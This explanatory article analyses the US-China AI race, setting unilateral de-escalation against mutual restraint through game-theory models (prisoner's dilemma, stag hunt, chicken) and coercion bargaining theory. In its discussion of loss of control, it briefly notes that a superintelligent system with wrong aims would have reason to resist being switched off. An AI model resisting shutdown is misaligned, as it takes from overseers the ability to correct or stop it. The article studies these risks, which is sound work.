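# Stepping back from an AI race alone or together: unilateral de-escalation, mutual restraint and the risk of provoking a rival

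## What ways out of an AI race does a state have?

An AI race is a contest in which states speed up their development of artificial intelligence because each fears that another will reach the goal first. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does most mental work at least as well as the most capable people, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far outperform them. Nearly all writing on the subject is about a race between the United States and China.

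A state that thinks the race is dangerous can step back without waiting for its rival to agree, which is called unilateral de-escalation. Alternatively, the two states can practise mutual restraint, where each accepts limits on the condition that the other keeps them too. The rival may exploit a unilateral step, and an agreement is of little use unless each side can check what the other is doing and respond to a breach.

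### Why race at all?

The winner of an AI race might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the winner can also keep that position indefinitely. The usual argument is that AI that helps build better systems could turn a small head start into a large one. The leading state might then design weapons that no rival can counter, or cripple other countries' computer networks. In the most alarming version, it could end nuclear deterrence by finding a rival's submarines and mobile missiles or by building an impenetrable missile defence.

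Fear probably drives states to race as much as hope does. A government that does not want to dominate anyone may still conclude that it cannot let someone else do so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They warn that officials who find falling behind unacceptable may tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology, much as the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" treated defeat as worse than nuclear war.

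AGI would quite possibly not give the winner of a race a decisive military advantage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would give its owner neither a first strike that reliably disarms a well-prepared nuclear state nor a perfect shield against such a state. Nobody could test either in real conditions, and the defender has too many ways to respond. Even a huge economic and conventional lead would then not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed peer. But Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, so the race could continue even if Fearon is right about the weapons.

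### What can go wrong

Rendall and colleagues distinguish three dangers: the rival may win, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of AI. At most one side can win, and a country that starts a race has no guarantee of winning it.

An AI race could lead to war in several ways. Militaries that hand more decisions to machines leave their leaders less time in a crisis, and a nuclear power that is falling behind might even automate the decision to launch. Analysts can count planes and missiles but not AI capability, so both sides might enter a war expecting to do well. And a state that sees its rival about to pull ahead has a motive to launch a preventive attack before the rival becomes too strong.

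Rendall and colleagues are cautious about how likely a preventive attack is. Leaders may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have seen something like it, and it is hard to imagine either country risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if the rival's systems were clearly improving themselves quickly. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Specialists disagree widely about the odds. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme and Zachary Burdette's team at the research institute RAND at the low one.

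Experts also disagree about whether a faster race makes war more likely. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in the years before AGI arrives, when each side is guessing at the other's abilities, and concludes that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because hurried developers cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, and competitors have good reasons to keep secrets.

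Loss of control has no counterpart in earlier arms races. Developers train a system by rewarding what it does, largely without knowing why it does it, so good behaviour in training is a poor guarantee of good behaviour later. A superintelligent system with the wrong aims might harm people simply by using resources they need, and would have reason to resist being switched off. Racing leaves less time and money for research on this problem and lets the least careful developer set the pace. The size of the risk is unsettled. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none.

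Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that make a race look necessary also make it dangerous. ASI would bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when developers would be most likely to lose control of it. A rational rival that foresaw such an advantage would have reason to attack. Someone who expects slow progress can reject this argument, but then has much less reason to race.

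The best-known case for racing anyway comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that a healthy lead improves safety because the leader can use part of it to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that this requires China not to respond while the United States pulls ahead, and Washington to care enough about safety to use the lead for it when the time comes. Nobody knows how much lead is enough, either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer. In practice the answer seemed to be "the larger, the better", and a government that believes this will never consider its lead large enough to slow down.

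### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China does not, at least in public, talk or act as if it is determined to get there before the United States. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who holds that American actors have built and promoted the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence almost entirely by themselves. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which stands to gain from the perceived threat. Washington has also allowed Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions, which is inconsistent with treating AI as a race for world dominance.

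The evidence on the other side is mostly about companies. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), collects remarks by the heads of Chinese laboratories. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these firms now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. A third reading, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, is that constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy priorities have Chinese developers racing along other lines of progress.

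None of this amounts to a state project to reach ASI first, and the public evidence for one does look thin, but such evidence is a weak guide to a programme that a government would want to hide. Wanting to develop quickly also differs from racing, which requires fear of the rival. That fear can develop later, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start to race if it comes to believe the American story. If they are right that China is not racing now, an American pause would concede less to China than people assume, and a highly public American sprint could prompt China to start racing.

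At the end of 2026, the United States and China were officially both competing and talking. In September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it to cover the testing of advanced models before release and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said that his country opposed "anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails" with President Xi. Bessent said that the two leaders wanted humans always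 to take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

These steps don't limit how fast either country develops AI. By early December the status of the dialogue was unclear, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said their companies had slowed internal development, and senior Chinese AI figures declined to do the same. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said "Development is paramount," though he would accept restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals.

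### Leaving alone and leaving together

The simplest thing a state can do alone is pause or slow down. This immediately relieves the pressure on its own developers, but a rival that keeps going may overtake it.

A state can also keep developing AI and promise not to use its lead to threaten anybody's survival. Patell and Guest call this "restraint", in a narrower sense than the mutual restraint defined above. The adversary must believe that the state will keep its promise. Words alone are "cheap talk", because an aggressive government would say the same things, wait until it had the advantage and then break its word. The remedies that Patell and Guest consider mostly give the state more to lose by breaking the promise or make breaking it impossible. They admit that reassuring the adversary is very hard if everybody is certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage. An adversary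 that is unsure of this needs less reassurance, just enough to keep it from attacking.

A state can also prepare to survive the rival's lead. To protect its nuclear deterrent, it can deploy decoys, vary its forces' routines, keep critical systems off networks and have other ways to deliver nuclear weapons ready. Fearon expects deterrence to hold because states can take such measures. They reduce what the rival gains by winning the race, and in the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a smaller advantage for the winner leaves more room for a stable mutual pause. These measures do not protect against an AI that escapes everyone's control.

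A treaty is the most ambitious joint exit. It might restrict work on superintelligence or stop frontier development altogether. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think such cooperation is far from unrealistic once governments see that a race is risky even for the winner. Each party would still have to worry about breakout, in which the other resumes development secretly or openly, and about the response window, the time it has to respond before a breakout becomes decisive. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that traditional arms control suits AI, because military and civilian systems are often functionally identical and inspectors would have to look into military and economic secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, so that outsiders could tell military AI from civilian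 AI.

States can also exchange steps without a treaty. One state makes a limited move, says what it would like in return, and goes further only if the other reciprocates. Neither has to ratify anything and either can stop at any time, which makes the arrangement easier to enter but less reliable.

Sharing safety research requires less trust than these other options, because no government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country can also do safety research alone and publish it, so leaving a race alone and leaving it together are not entirely separate options.

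A state can also stay in the race. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare an internationally coordinated halt with three other courses: a US national project that races for control of AI worldwide, the current light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which countries hold back each other's AI by threatening sabotage. They rate the risks as follows.

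| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" here means that bad values or a bad regime become permanent. The ratings are the judgements of two researchers at an institute that favours a halt, and nobody has measured these risks. The "low" rating for war under a halt also seems to depend on the halt holding, since a suspected breakout could itself cause a crisis.

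### Threats, and a puzzle about warnings

In a standoff of mutual sabotage, each state relies on coercion, the use of threats to make a rival give something up (compellence) or refrain from acting (deterrence). A state is trying to compel if it threatens to wreck a data centre unless the owner stops a training run, and to deter if it threatens to wreck the centre should a run ever begin. Either way, the rival has to believe the threat, and that depends on the threatening state's power and its resolve, meaning how much loss or risk it will accept rather than give way.

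Suppose a mother driving her family to the seaside tells two quarrelling children that she will turn the car round if they don't stop. She could do it, but she has made the same threat on every trip and the hotel is already paid for, so the children carry on. If she means it this time, everybody loses the holiday because the children underestimated her resolve. They would have kept quiet had they believed her.

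Better information does not always help, because a true warning that makes one side more careful can make the other bolder. Suppose Washington thinks Beijing would never attack an American data centre, when in fact it would. A convincing warning makes Washington more careful. But Beijing may notice that Washington now takes its threats seriously, and demand more than it dared to before. In models of coercion, this counts as greater aggression, which refers to how much a side demands or how hard it presses, whether or not it uses force.

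Net risk, the total chance of war or catastrophe after both sides have adjusted, is what counts. In an invented example, the chance of war is 10%, and the warning would cut it to 6% if Beijing's conduct stayed the same, a direct effect of four points. If Beijing's new demands add two points, net risk is 8% and the warning has helped. If they add five, net risk is 11%, and everyone would have been safer if Washington had stayed mistaken. A pause or a public promise also changes what a rival believes, so the same calculation applies.

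## When one side holds back, does the other follow or take advantage?

A rival that sees a state hold back may do the same, or it may keep racing and gain an advantage. Game theorists list what each side gets from every combination of choices, then work out each side's best response to each choice its rival could make. Most of the argument about AI uses one of three simple games, and restraint by one side alone has a different outcome in each.

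### Three games

In the tables below, Washington's payoff comes first in each cell and Beijing's second, and a higher payoff is better. The numbers are invented and already adjusted for the chance of disaster.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is best whatever the rival does.

| | Beijing holds back | Beijing races |
|---|---|---|
| Washington holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Washington races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

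If Beijing holds back, Washington gets a payoff of 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If Beijing races, Washington gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. Beijing faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 5, although each would get 6 if both held back. If Washington then holds back alone, it drops from 5 to 3 while Beijing rises from 5 to 7, so Beijing has no reason to follow.

In a trust dilemma, a state wants to race only if its rival races. The older name, stag hunt, comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but who will each chase a hare if they doubt the others will stay.

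| | Beijing holds back | Beijing races |
|---|---|---|
| Washington holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Washington races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Mutual restraint and a mutual race are now both stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own choice alone (a Nash equilibrium). A state that holds back alone gets 1, the worst payoff in the table, so it has to be fairly sure that its rival will hold back too. If Washington thinks that Beijing will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 6p + 1(1 − p) and racing is worth 5p + 3(1 − p), so holding back is better only when p is above two thirds. Washington can still end a race by stopping first, because once Beijing sees that Washington has stopped and believes that it will stay stopped, Beijing's best reply is to stop as well.

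The game of Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other to see who swerves. In an AI race of this kind, a state wants to race only if its rival holds back.

| | Beijing holds back | Beijing races |
|---|---|---|
| Washington holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Washington races | 7, 3 | 2, 2 |

The only change from the prisoner's dilemma is that a mutual race now gives each side 2 instead of 5, which makes it the worst outcome for both. If Washington holds back, Beijing takes advantage by racing and gets 7, but Washington still gets 3, rather than the 2 it would get if it raced too. Each side wants the other to yield, so both have a reason to look as though they never will.

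### The prize against the danger

Which game describes the AI race depends partly on how the prize for winning compares with the danger of hurrying. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reduces this comparison to one formula. In its model, two countries each choose between baseline development and accelerated development, which is faster because it spends less on managing risk. Exactly one wins the race to AGI. The winner receives A, and the loser receives a smaller amount B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount c, which stands for loss of control, misuse or war.

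A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If the cost, c, is smaller than this gain, the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma above, and if it is larger, they are those of the stag hunt. For example, when A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter, the gain is 2, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1 and a stag hunt if c is 3. Despite the paper's title, then, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only for governments that think the advantage of hurrying outweighs the danger.

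In this model, one country's restraint alone does not make anyone safer. Once the rival accelerates, both countries lose c, even if the careful one wins, so the best reply to acceleration is always to accelerate. This is a strong assumption, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two hurried programmes were more dangerous than one. Suppose that one hurried programme lowers everyone's payoff by 1 and two lower it by 4. With the same gain of 2, the game becomes chicken. This happens whenever the gain is greater than the loss from one racer but smaller than the extra loss from a second. The same gain can produce any of the three games, depending on losses that nobody has measured.

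The calculation so far treats the choice as final, but governments can change course. If two countries play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with no known end, each may stick to the baseline for fear that cheating now will start a permanent race. This fails if both know which round is the last. Neither can be punished for cheating in that round, so both will cheat. The threat of a race therefore can't deter cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

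AGI makes the threat less reliable because its arrival ends the game, possibly before any punishment begins. Abraham and colleagues include a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each round, and let countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress until it does. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, a country earns 1 per round while both stick to the baseline, 0.5 while both accelerate, and 1.2 when it accelerates alone. By their formula, the threat of a permanent race then sustains restraint as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below about 55%. A country that cheats would lose far more in future returns than it could gain if that chance were 10%, but would benefit overall if it were 90%.

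In a repeated game, the threat of retaliation therefore works best while AGI is distant and, awkwardly, weakens as AGI gets close. Even when AGI is far off, the threat works only if racing would leave both sides worse off in the meantime than mutual caution would. If faster progress brings everyone more revenue before AGI arrives, which seems quite possible, a permanent race isn't much of a punishment.

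### Is it worth winning alone?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman reject the prisoner's dilemma. They assume that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that the winner of a race would face the risks of attack and loss of control, as well as a concentration of power at home that could destroy its political order. A state that fits their assumptions would therefore rather nobody built ASI than build it first.

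Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for a mutual race, with 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for the one it leaves behind. (In the usual reading order, their printed table gives the 2 to the state left behind. That would make restraint best in every case, but their text clearly describes a stag hunt.)

The result depends on how much states value winning alone. If they value it more than mutual restraint, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman keep this value low partly by assuming that states want security rather than domination. That assumption is reasonable in a reply to people who say they want to race only for defensive reasons, but a government that valued domination for its own sake, or felt confident it could manage the dangers, might not accept it.

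They also give an example in which fear of the rival is enough to make a survival-minded state go ahead. The United States is on the verge of ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI instead, and it considers a Chinese ASI equally disastrous whether or not China can control it. The United States goes ahead because 10% is less than 20%. It would stop if it could lower its estimate of the chance that China goes ahead to below 10%, which is why the two authors so strongly emphasize checking what the rival is doing.

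Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same game in *Against racing to AGI* by starting with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and revising its payoffs one argument at a time.

| Argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race raises catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
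| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The argument about catastrophic risks takes up much of their paper, but it doesn't change the game by itself. Each side still does best to race as long as falling behind is even worse than a mutual race. Doubts about domination remove the temptation to race alone, and the benefits of cooperation then make mutual restraint strictly better. As in *The Manhattan Trap*, the result depends on whether each side prefers holding back together to winning alone.

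They ask readers to attach meaning only to the order of the payoffs. The order is enough to identify a stag hunt, but not to determine whether a government should hold back in one. With the numbers in the last row, a state should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above one third. That threshold is one ninth with Katzke and Futerman's numbers and two thirds in the stag hunt in the opening tables. A government could therefore accept that the race is a stag hunt and still not trust its rival enough to stop.

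Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also set aside the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. If extinction is that much worse, a mutual race could be worse than being left behind. With that change, the top row of the table becomes a game of chicken, and in the bottom row restraint becomes the best choice whatever the rival does.

They take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race whatever the state does. They think no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to do so, partly by convincing it that mutual restraint is hopeless. This is a claim about how governments form expectations, and the payoff tables can neither support nor refute it.

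### When the rival is going ahead anyway

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies the situation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call unrealistic. Two players are close to AGI, and each compares deploying first with letting the other deploy first. A system that works is worth V. It is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it isn't safe, it causes a disaster in which each player loses D. The player that deploys also pays an investment cost I.

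If the winner takes everything, leading is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I and following is worth −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a player leads or follows, so a player prefers to lead whenever V is above I/π, however large the disaster would be. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive.

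Suppose I is 1, π is 0.8 and D is 20. Each player will want to deploy first once the system is worth 1.25. Given the risk of disaster, however, a player can expect to gain from deploying only if the system is worth more than 6.25. Between those values, the players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, which is why Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If D doubles to 40, the players still deploy at 1.25 but the break-even value rises to 11.25, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

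Sharing the prize reverses the result. If the loser were certain to receive half of the benefits, nobody would gain by being first. With D at 20, a share of about 44% would be enough to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two players combined. A penalty that only the deploying side pays also works, because it doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that the penalty would have to be 2D to account for the harm to both players. Tan admits that no company or government could put up enough collateral to cover the end of the world, but a smaller penalty would still delay deployment somewhat.

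The race gets worse if a player believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, because deploying first then looks like a way to prevent a disaster. The larger the disaster, the stronger the reason to hurry. With D at 20, a player that thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance would want to deploy first even if the system were worth nothing. If both players think this way, the developers who most fear a disaster may hurry the most.

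Tan also predicts that smaller AI disasters would not slow the race, because they do not change the winner's prize. This prediction seems too strong even within the model. Although the harm from a disaster cancels out, the probability that the system works still affects when the players deploy. An accident that cut both players' confidence in safety from 80% to 40% would double the value at which they deploy, from 1.25 to 2.5, though they would still deploy much too early.

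Tan's finding is compatible with Abraham and colleagues' result that a large enough danger makes mutual restraint stable. Countries in Abraham and colleagues' model choose before the race starts and may find that the rival has held back, whereas Tan's players assume that somebody is about to deploy. Once the rival accelerates, the severity of the disaster cancels out of the RAND calculation too. The models differ in whether a state that holds back can expect its rival to stop. If it can't, the severity of the disaster is no argument for restraint in either model.

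### When a lone pause pays

A state might have a reason to pause even against a determined racer if its own caution still made disaster less likely. The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, allows for this. In the model, a state that "pauses" develops ASI slowly and carefully, so it can still win. If it does, it is safe, whereas a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its ASI. The authors chose the 15% figure with surveys in mind in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale.

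Each state's best choice depends on C, the harm from losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. When C is low, each state does best to race whatever the other does. When C is intermediate, the game is a stag hunt, in which each state does best to match the other's choice. When C is high, each state does best to pause even if the other races. The paper's formulas give the following thresholds for two equally capable states.

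| Assumptions | Race whatever the rival does if C is below | Pause whatever the rival does if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage 30% smaller, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

"Uncertainty" here means how weakly being ahead is connected with winning. When the connection is weak, cutting corners improves a state's chances less, so the state has less reason to accept the danger.

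With equal capabilities and low uncertainty, a state that pauses alone still wins about 18% of the time. The chance of disaster falls from 15% to about 12%, too small a drop to justify probably losing the race unless C is very large. A frontrunner gains more by pausing alone. Suppose its lead gives it an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If it pauses while the laggard races, it still wins 62% of the time, and the chance of disaster drops below 6%. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner should pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard should race.

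*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calls this case "subversion". The laggard takes advantage of the pause, and its chance of winning roughly triples from 12% to 38%. Yet a disaster is much less likely than if both had raced. If the model is even roughly right, a lone pause isn't necessarily a mistake just because the rival doesn't follow, at least for a state with a comfortable lead.

The paper cites open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes as evidence that the perceived cost of losing control, C, is rising. These suggest that more people are worried, but they don't show whether any government would put C above 0.8, let alone 1.6.

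### Replies that match and replies that offset

Real governments decide whether to race and how hard, and a small step back may get a small response. Economists call two sides' choices strategic complements if more aggression by one makes more aggression the other's best reply, and strategic substitutes if it makes less aggression the best reply. A rival therefore follows restraint if the choices are complements and takes advantage of it if they are substitutes. The standard examples are the stag hunt for complements and the game of chicken for substitutes.

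The choices in the opening tables' prisoner's dilemma are also complements, in a weak sense. Beijing gains 2 by racing if Washington races, but only 1 if Washington holds back. American restraint weakens Beijing's motive to race without removing it, so it could still lead Beijing to hold back if racing had some other drawback. In the version of the RAND model where each racer adds to the danger, the choices become substitutes if the second racer adds more danger than the first.

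*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) derives the two cases from more basic features of a dispute. Its model concerns territory, not AI. Each of two states either accepts the status quo or makes an irreversible challenge, and neither knows how burdensome a challenge would be for the other to make. If only one state challenges, the other can give ground or fight. If both challenge, they fight. A state may challenge because it fears losing ground to an aggressive rival or hopes to take ground from a passive one. The states' choices are complements when fear is the stronger motive and substitutes when hope is.

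An invented example shows how the balance can shift. Two equally strong states each hold half of a territory. Each state values a share of the territory at the share's square root, so the whole is worth 1 and half is worth 0.71. If a state resists a challenge, the challenger has a 90% chance of winning. Fighting reduces each side's outcome by 0.05 on the same scale.

Before subtracting the cost of making a challenge, a state that expects its rival to challenge gains 0.40 by challenging too, because it would otherwise have to give up nearly everything. If it expects its rival to stay passive, it gains only 0.29 by challenging. Fear is therefore the stronger motive, and the choices are complements, meaning each state has more reason to challenge when it expects the other to do so. If the cost of fighting rises to 0.40, a state gains only 0.10 by challenging an aggressive rival but still gains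 0.29 by challenging a passive one. Each state then has more reason to challenge when it expects the other to give way.

Baliga and Sjöström find that the two sides' choices are strategic complements, meaning that restraint by one encourages restraint by the other, only when conflict would do little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise the choices are strategic substitutes, and restraint by one side encourages the other to be more aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström interpret the Cold War as a series of games of chicken because a nuclear war would have been so destructive. By the same reasoning, a contest over AI between nuclear powers might also involve strategic substitutes, so the side that held back would invite more pressure.

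Their result, however, assumes that a state can always avoid war by giving way. They note that if states fear a surprise attack that leads straight to war, the two sides' choices can be complements even when conflict would be very damaging. A preventive strike on a rival's data centres would be more like a surprise attack, so the model gives no single answer for AI. A rival may follow restraint that calms a fear of attack, but may not if the restraint looks like a willingness to back down.

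In the model, making war more destructive can also make it more likely. As the expected damage rises from a low level, a challenged state becomes willing to give up more, which makes challenging it more tempting. Conflict becomes more likely until the expected damage is so great that a challenged state would surrender everything. Beyond that point, a challenger can't extract any more, and further increases in expected damage make both sides cautious.

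### How a lone step changes the danger

Suppose that two states have aggression levels a1 and a2, and that each adjusts to the other according to these rules:

a1 = k1 − 0.5 a2

a2 = k2 − 0.5 a1

These rules and all the numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Each k is how aggressive a state would be if the other were completely passive. The minus signs make the choices substitutes, so when one state changes its aggression, the other changes its own by half as much in the opposite direction.

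State 1 now takes a step that lowers k1 by 0.12. If State 2 didn't react, a1 would also fall by 0.12. But State 2 presses harder, State 1 gives way a little more, and so on until they settle. By then a1 has fallen by 0.16 and a2 has risen by 0.08.

Next, let the risk of war be a1 times a2. Multiplying makes sense if war requires both sides to press, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where the probability of conflict is one side's chance of challenging times the other's. The table gives the risk for two starting positions.

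| | Start at a1 = 0.8, a2 = 0.2 | Start at a1 = 0.5, a2 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any step | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| State 1 steps back alone | 0.179 | 0.197 |
| Both step back | 0.086 | 0.176 |

When the two states start level, a step back by State 1 alone lowers the risk, even though State 2 takes advantage by becoming more aggressive. State 1's restraint reduces the risk by more than State 2's added aggression raises it. Baliga and Sjöström mention a similar result from their earlier work, in which pacifists can prevent conflict by persuading one side to back down when actions are strategic substitutes.

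When State 1 starts out much more aggressive, the same step raises the risk because it weakens State 2's caution, which had kept the peace. For small steps under these rules, the risk rises if the state that steps back is more than twice as aggressive as its rival. If the milder state took the step instead, the risk would fall from 0.160 to 0.035. Yet the more aggressive state is probably the one that everyone else is urging to step back.

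If both states lower their k by 0.12, each ends up 0.08 less aggressive, and the risk falls from either starting point. Each state still reacts to the other, but these reactions only partly offset the reductions.

Changing the minus signs to plus signs turns the choices into complements. State 1's lone step again lowers a1 by 0.16, but now a2 also falls by 0.08. Starting from the same aggression levels, the risk drops from 0.160 to 0.077 in the unequal case and from 0.250 to 0.143 in the equal one. In this example, a lone step that the rival follows reduces the risk more than a joint step does when the choices are substitutes.

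The product is a poor measure of dangers that one developer can cause alone, such as losing control of an AI system. The sum of the two levels may be a better rough guide. With substitutes, State 1's lone step from either starting point lowers the sum from 1.00 to 0.92. The same step could therefore make an accident less likely and a war more likely.

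## Why can correcting one side's underestimation make the other more aggressive?

The last numerical example assumed that one state presses harder when the other holds back. Bargaining theory offers a possible explanation. It treats a threat as part of a negotiation in which one side makes a demand, the other accepts or refuses, and refusal leads to war. Once its rival stops underestimating it, a state can expect less resistance, so it may demand more.

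### Why do costly wars happen?

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this the central puzzle about war. He argues that an explanation must show why the two sides couldn't find a deal that both preferred to fighting, and not only that a leader expected the gains from war to outweigh the losses.

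There is usually a deal that both sides prefer to war. Suppose that A and B dispute something worth 1, that each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and that war costs each side 0.1. Each can then expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting, so both are better off with any division that gives each of them more than 0.4. If A's chance of winning were 80%, A would want at least 0.7 and B would settle for 0.1, so A would get a better deal, but there would still be divisions that both prefer to war.

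Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments may fight anyway. One is private information. Each government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and it can get a better deal by exaggerating them, so the rival can't simply ask and believe the answer. The other is a commitment problem, in which a deal exists but one side would later have a reason to break it. He classes preventive war as a commitment problem.

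*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both reasons to a race for superintelligence and gives more weight to commitment. If that is right, correcting a rival's mistaken estimates can remove only part of the danger, because a state that knows exactly how strong its rival is may still fear what that rival will do after growing stronger.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. It compares explaining why a particular crisis ended in war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Such models are therefore better at showing what makes war more or less likely than at predicting a particular war.

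### How much should a state demand?

A state that makes a threat wants the largest concession it can get without a fight, but the more it asks for, the more likely a fight becomes. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models this trade-off. A "coercer" demands a share of something its target owns, and the target either accepts or fights a war in which the winner takes everything. The coercer doesn't know whether its target is "tough", meaning war would do it relatively little harm, or "weak".

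Suppose the coercer has an even chance of winning, and war would cost the coercer 0.1, a tough target 0.1 and a weak target 0.3. A tough target will give up as much as 0.6 to avoid war, and a weak one as much as 0.8. The coercer's only sensible demands are therefore 0.6, which it is sure to get, and 0.8, which means fighting if the target turns out to be tough.

Fighting is worth 0.4 to the coercer. Compared with the safe demand, asking for 0.8 wins it an extra 0.2 from a weak target and loses it 0.2 against a tough one, so the gamble pays only if the chance of meeting a tough target is below 50%. In general, Sechser finds that the threshold is

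(weak target's cost − tough target's cost) / (coercer's cost + weak target's cost)

which here is 0.2 divided by 0.4.

A stronger coercer gambles more readily. Suppose its chance of winning rises to 55%, its own war cost falls to 0.05, and the target's possible costs rise by half, to 0.15 and 0.45. The safe demand is then 0.7 and the risky one is 1, the whole prize. The threshold rises to 60%, so a coercer with a 55% chance of meeting a tough target now makes the risky demand, when before it would have made the safe one.

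Sechser concludes that threats by more powerful states are more likely to fail, because those states ask for more. To quantify this, he assumes that the chance of meeting a tough target is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall chance of a refusal is then half the square of the threshold, so in this example it rises from 12.5% to 18%. The stronger coercer accepts the greater risk because it still does better on average.

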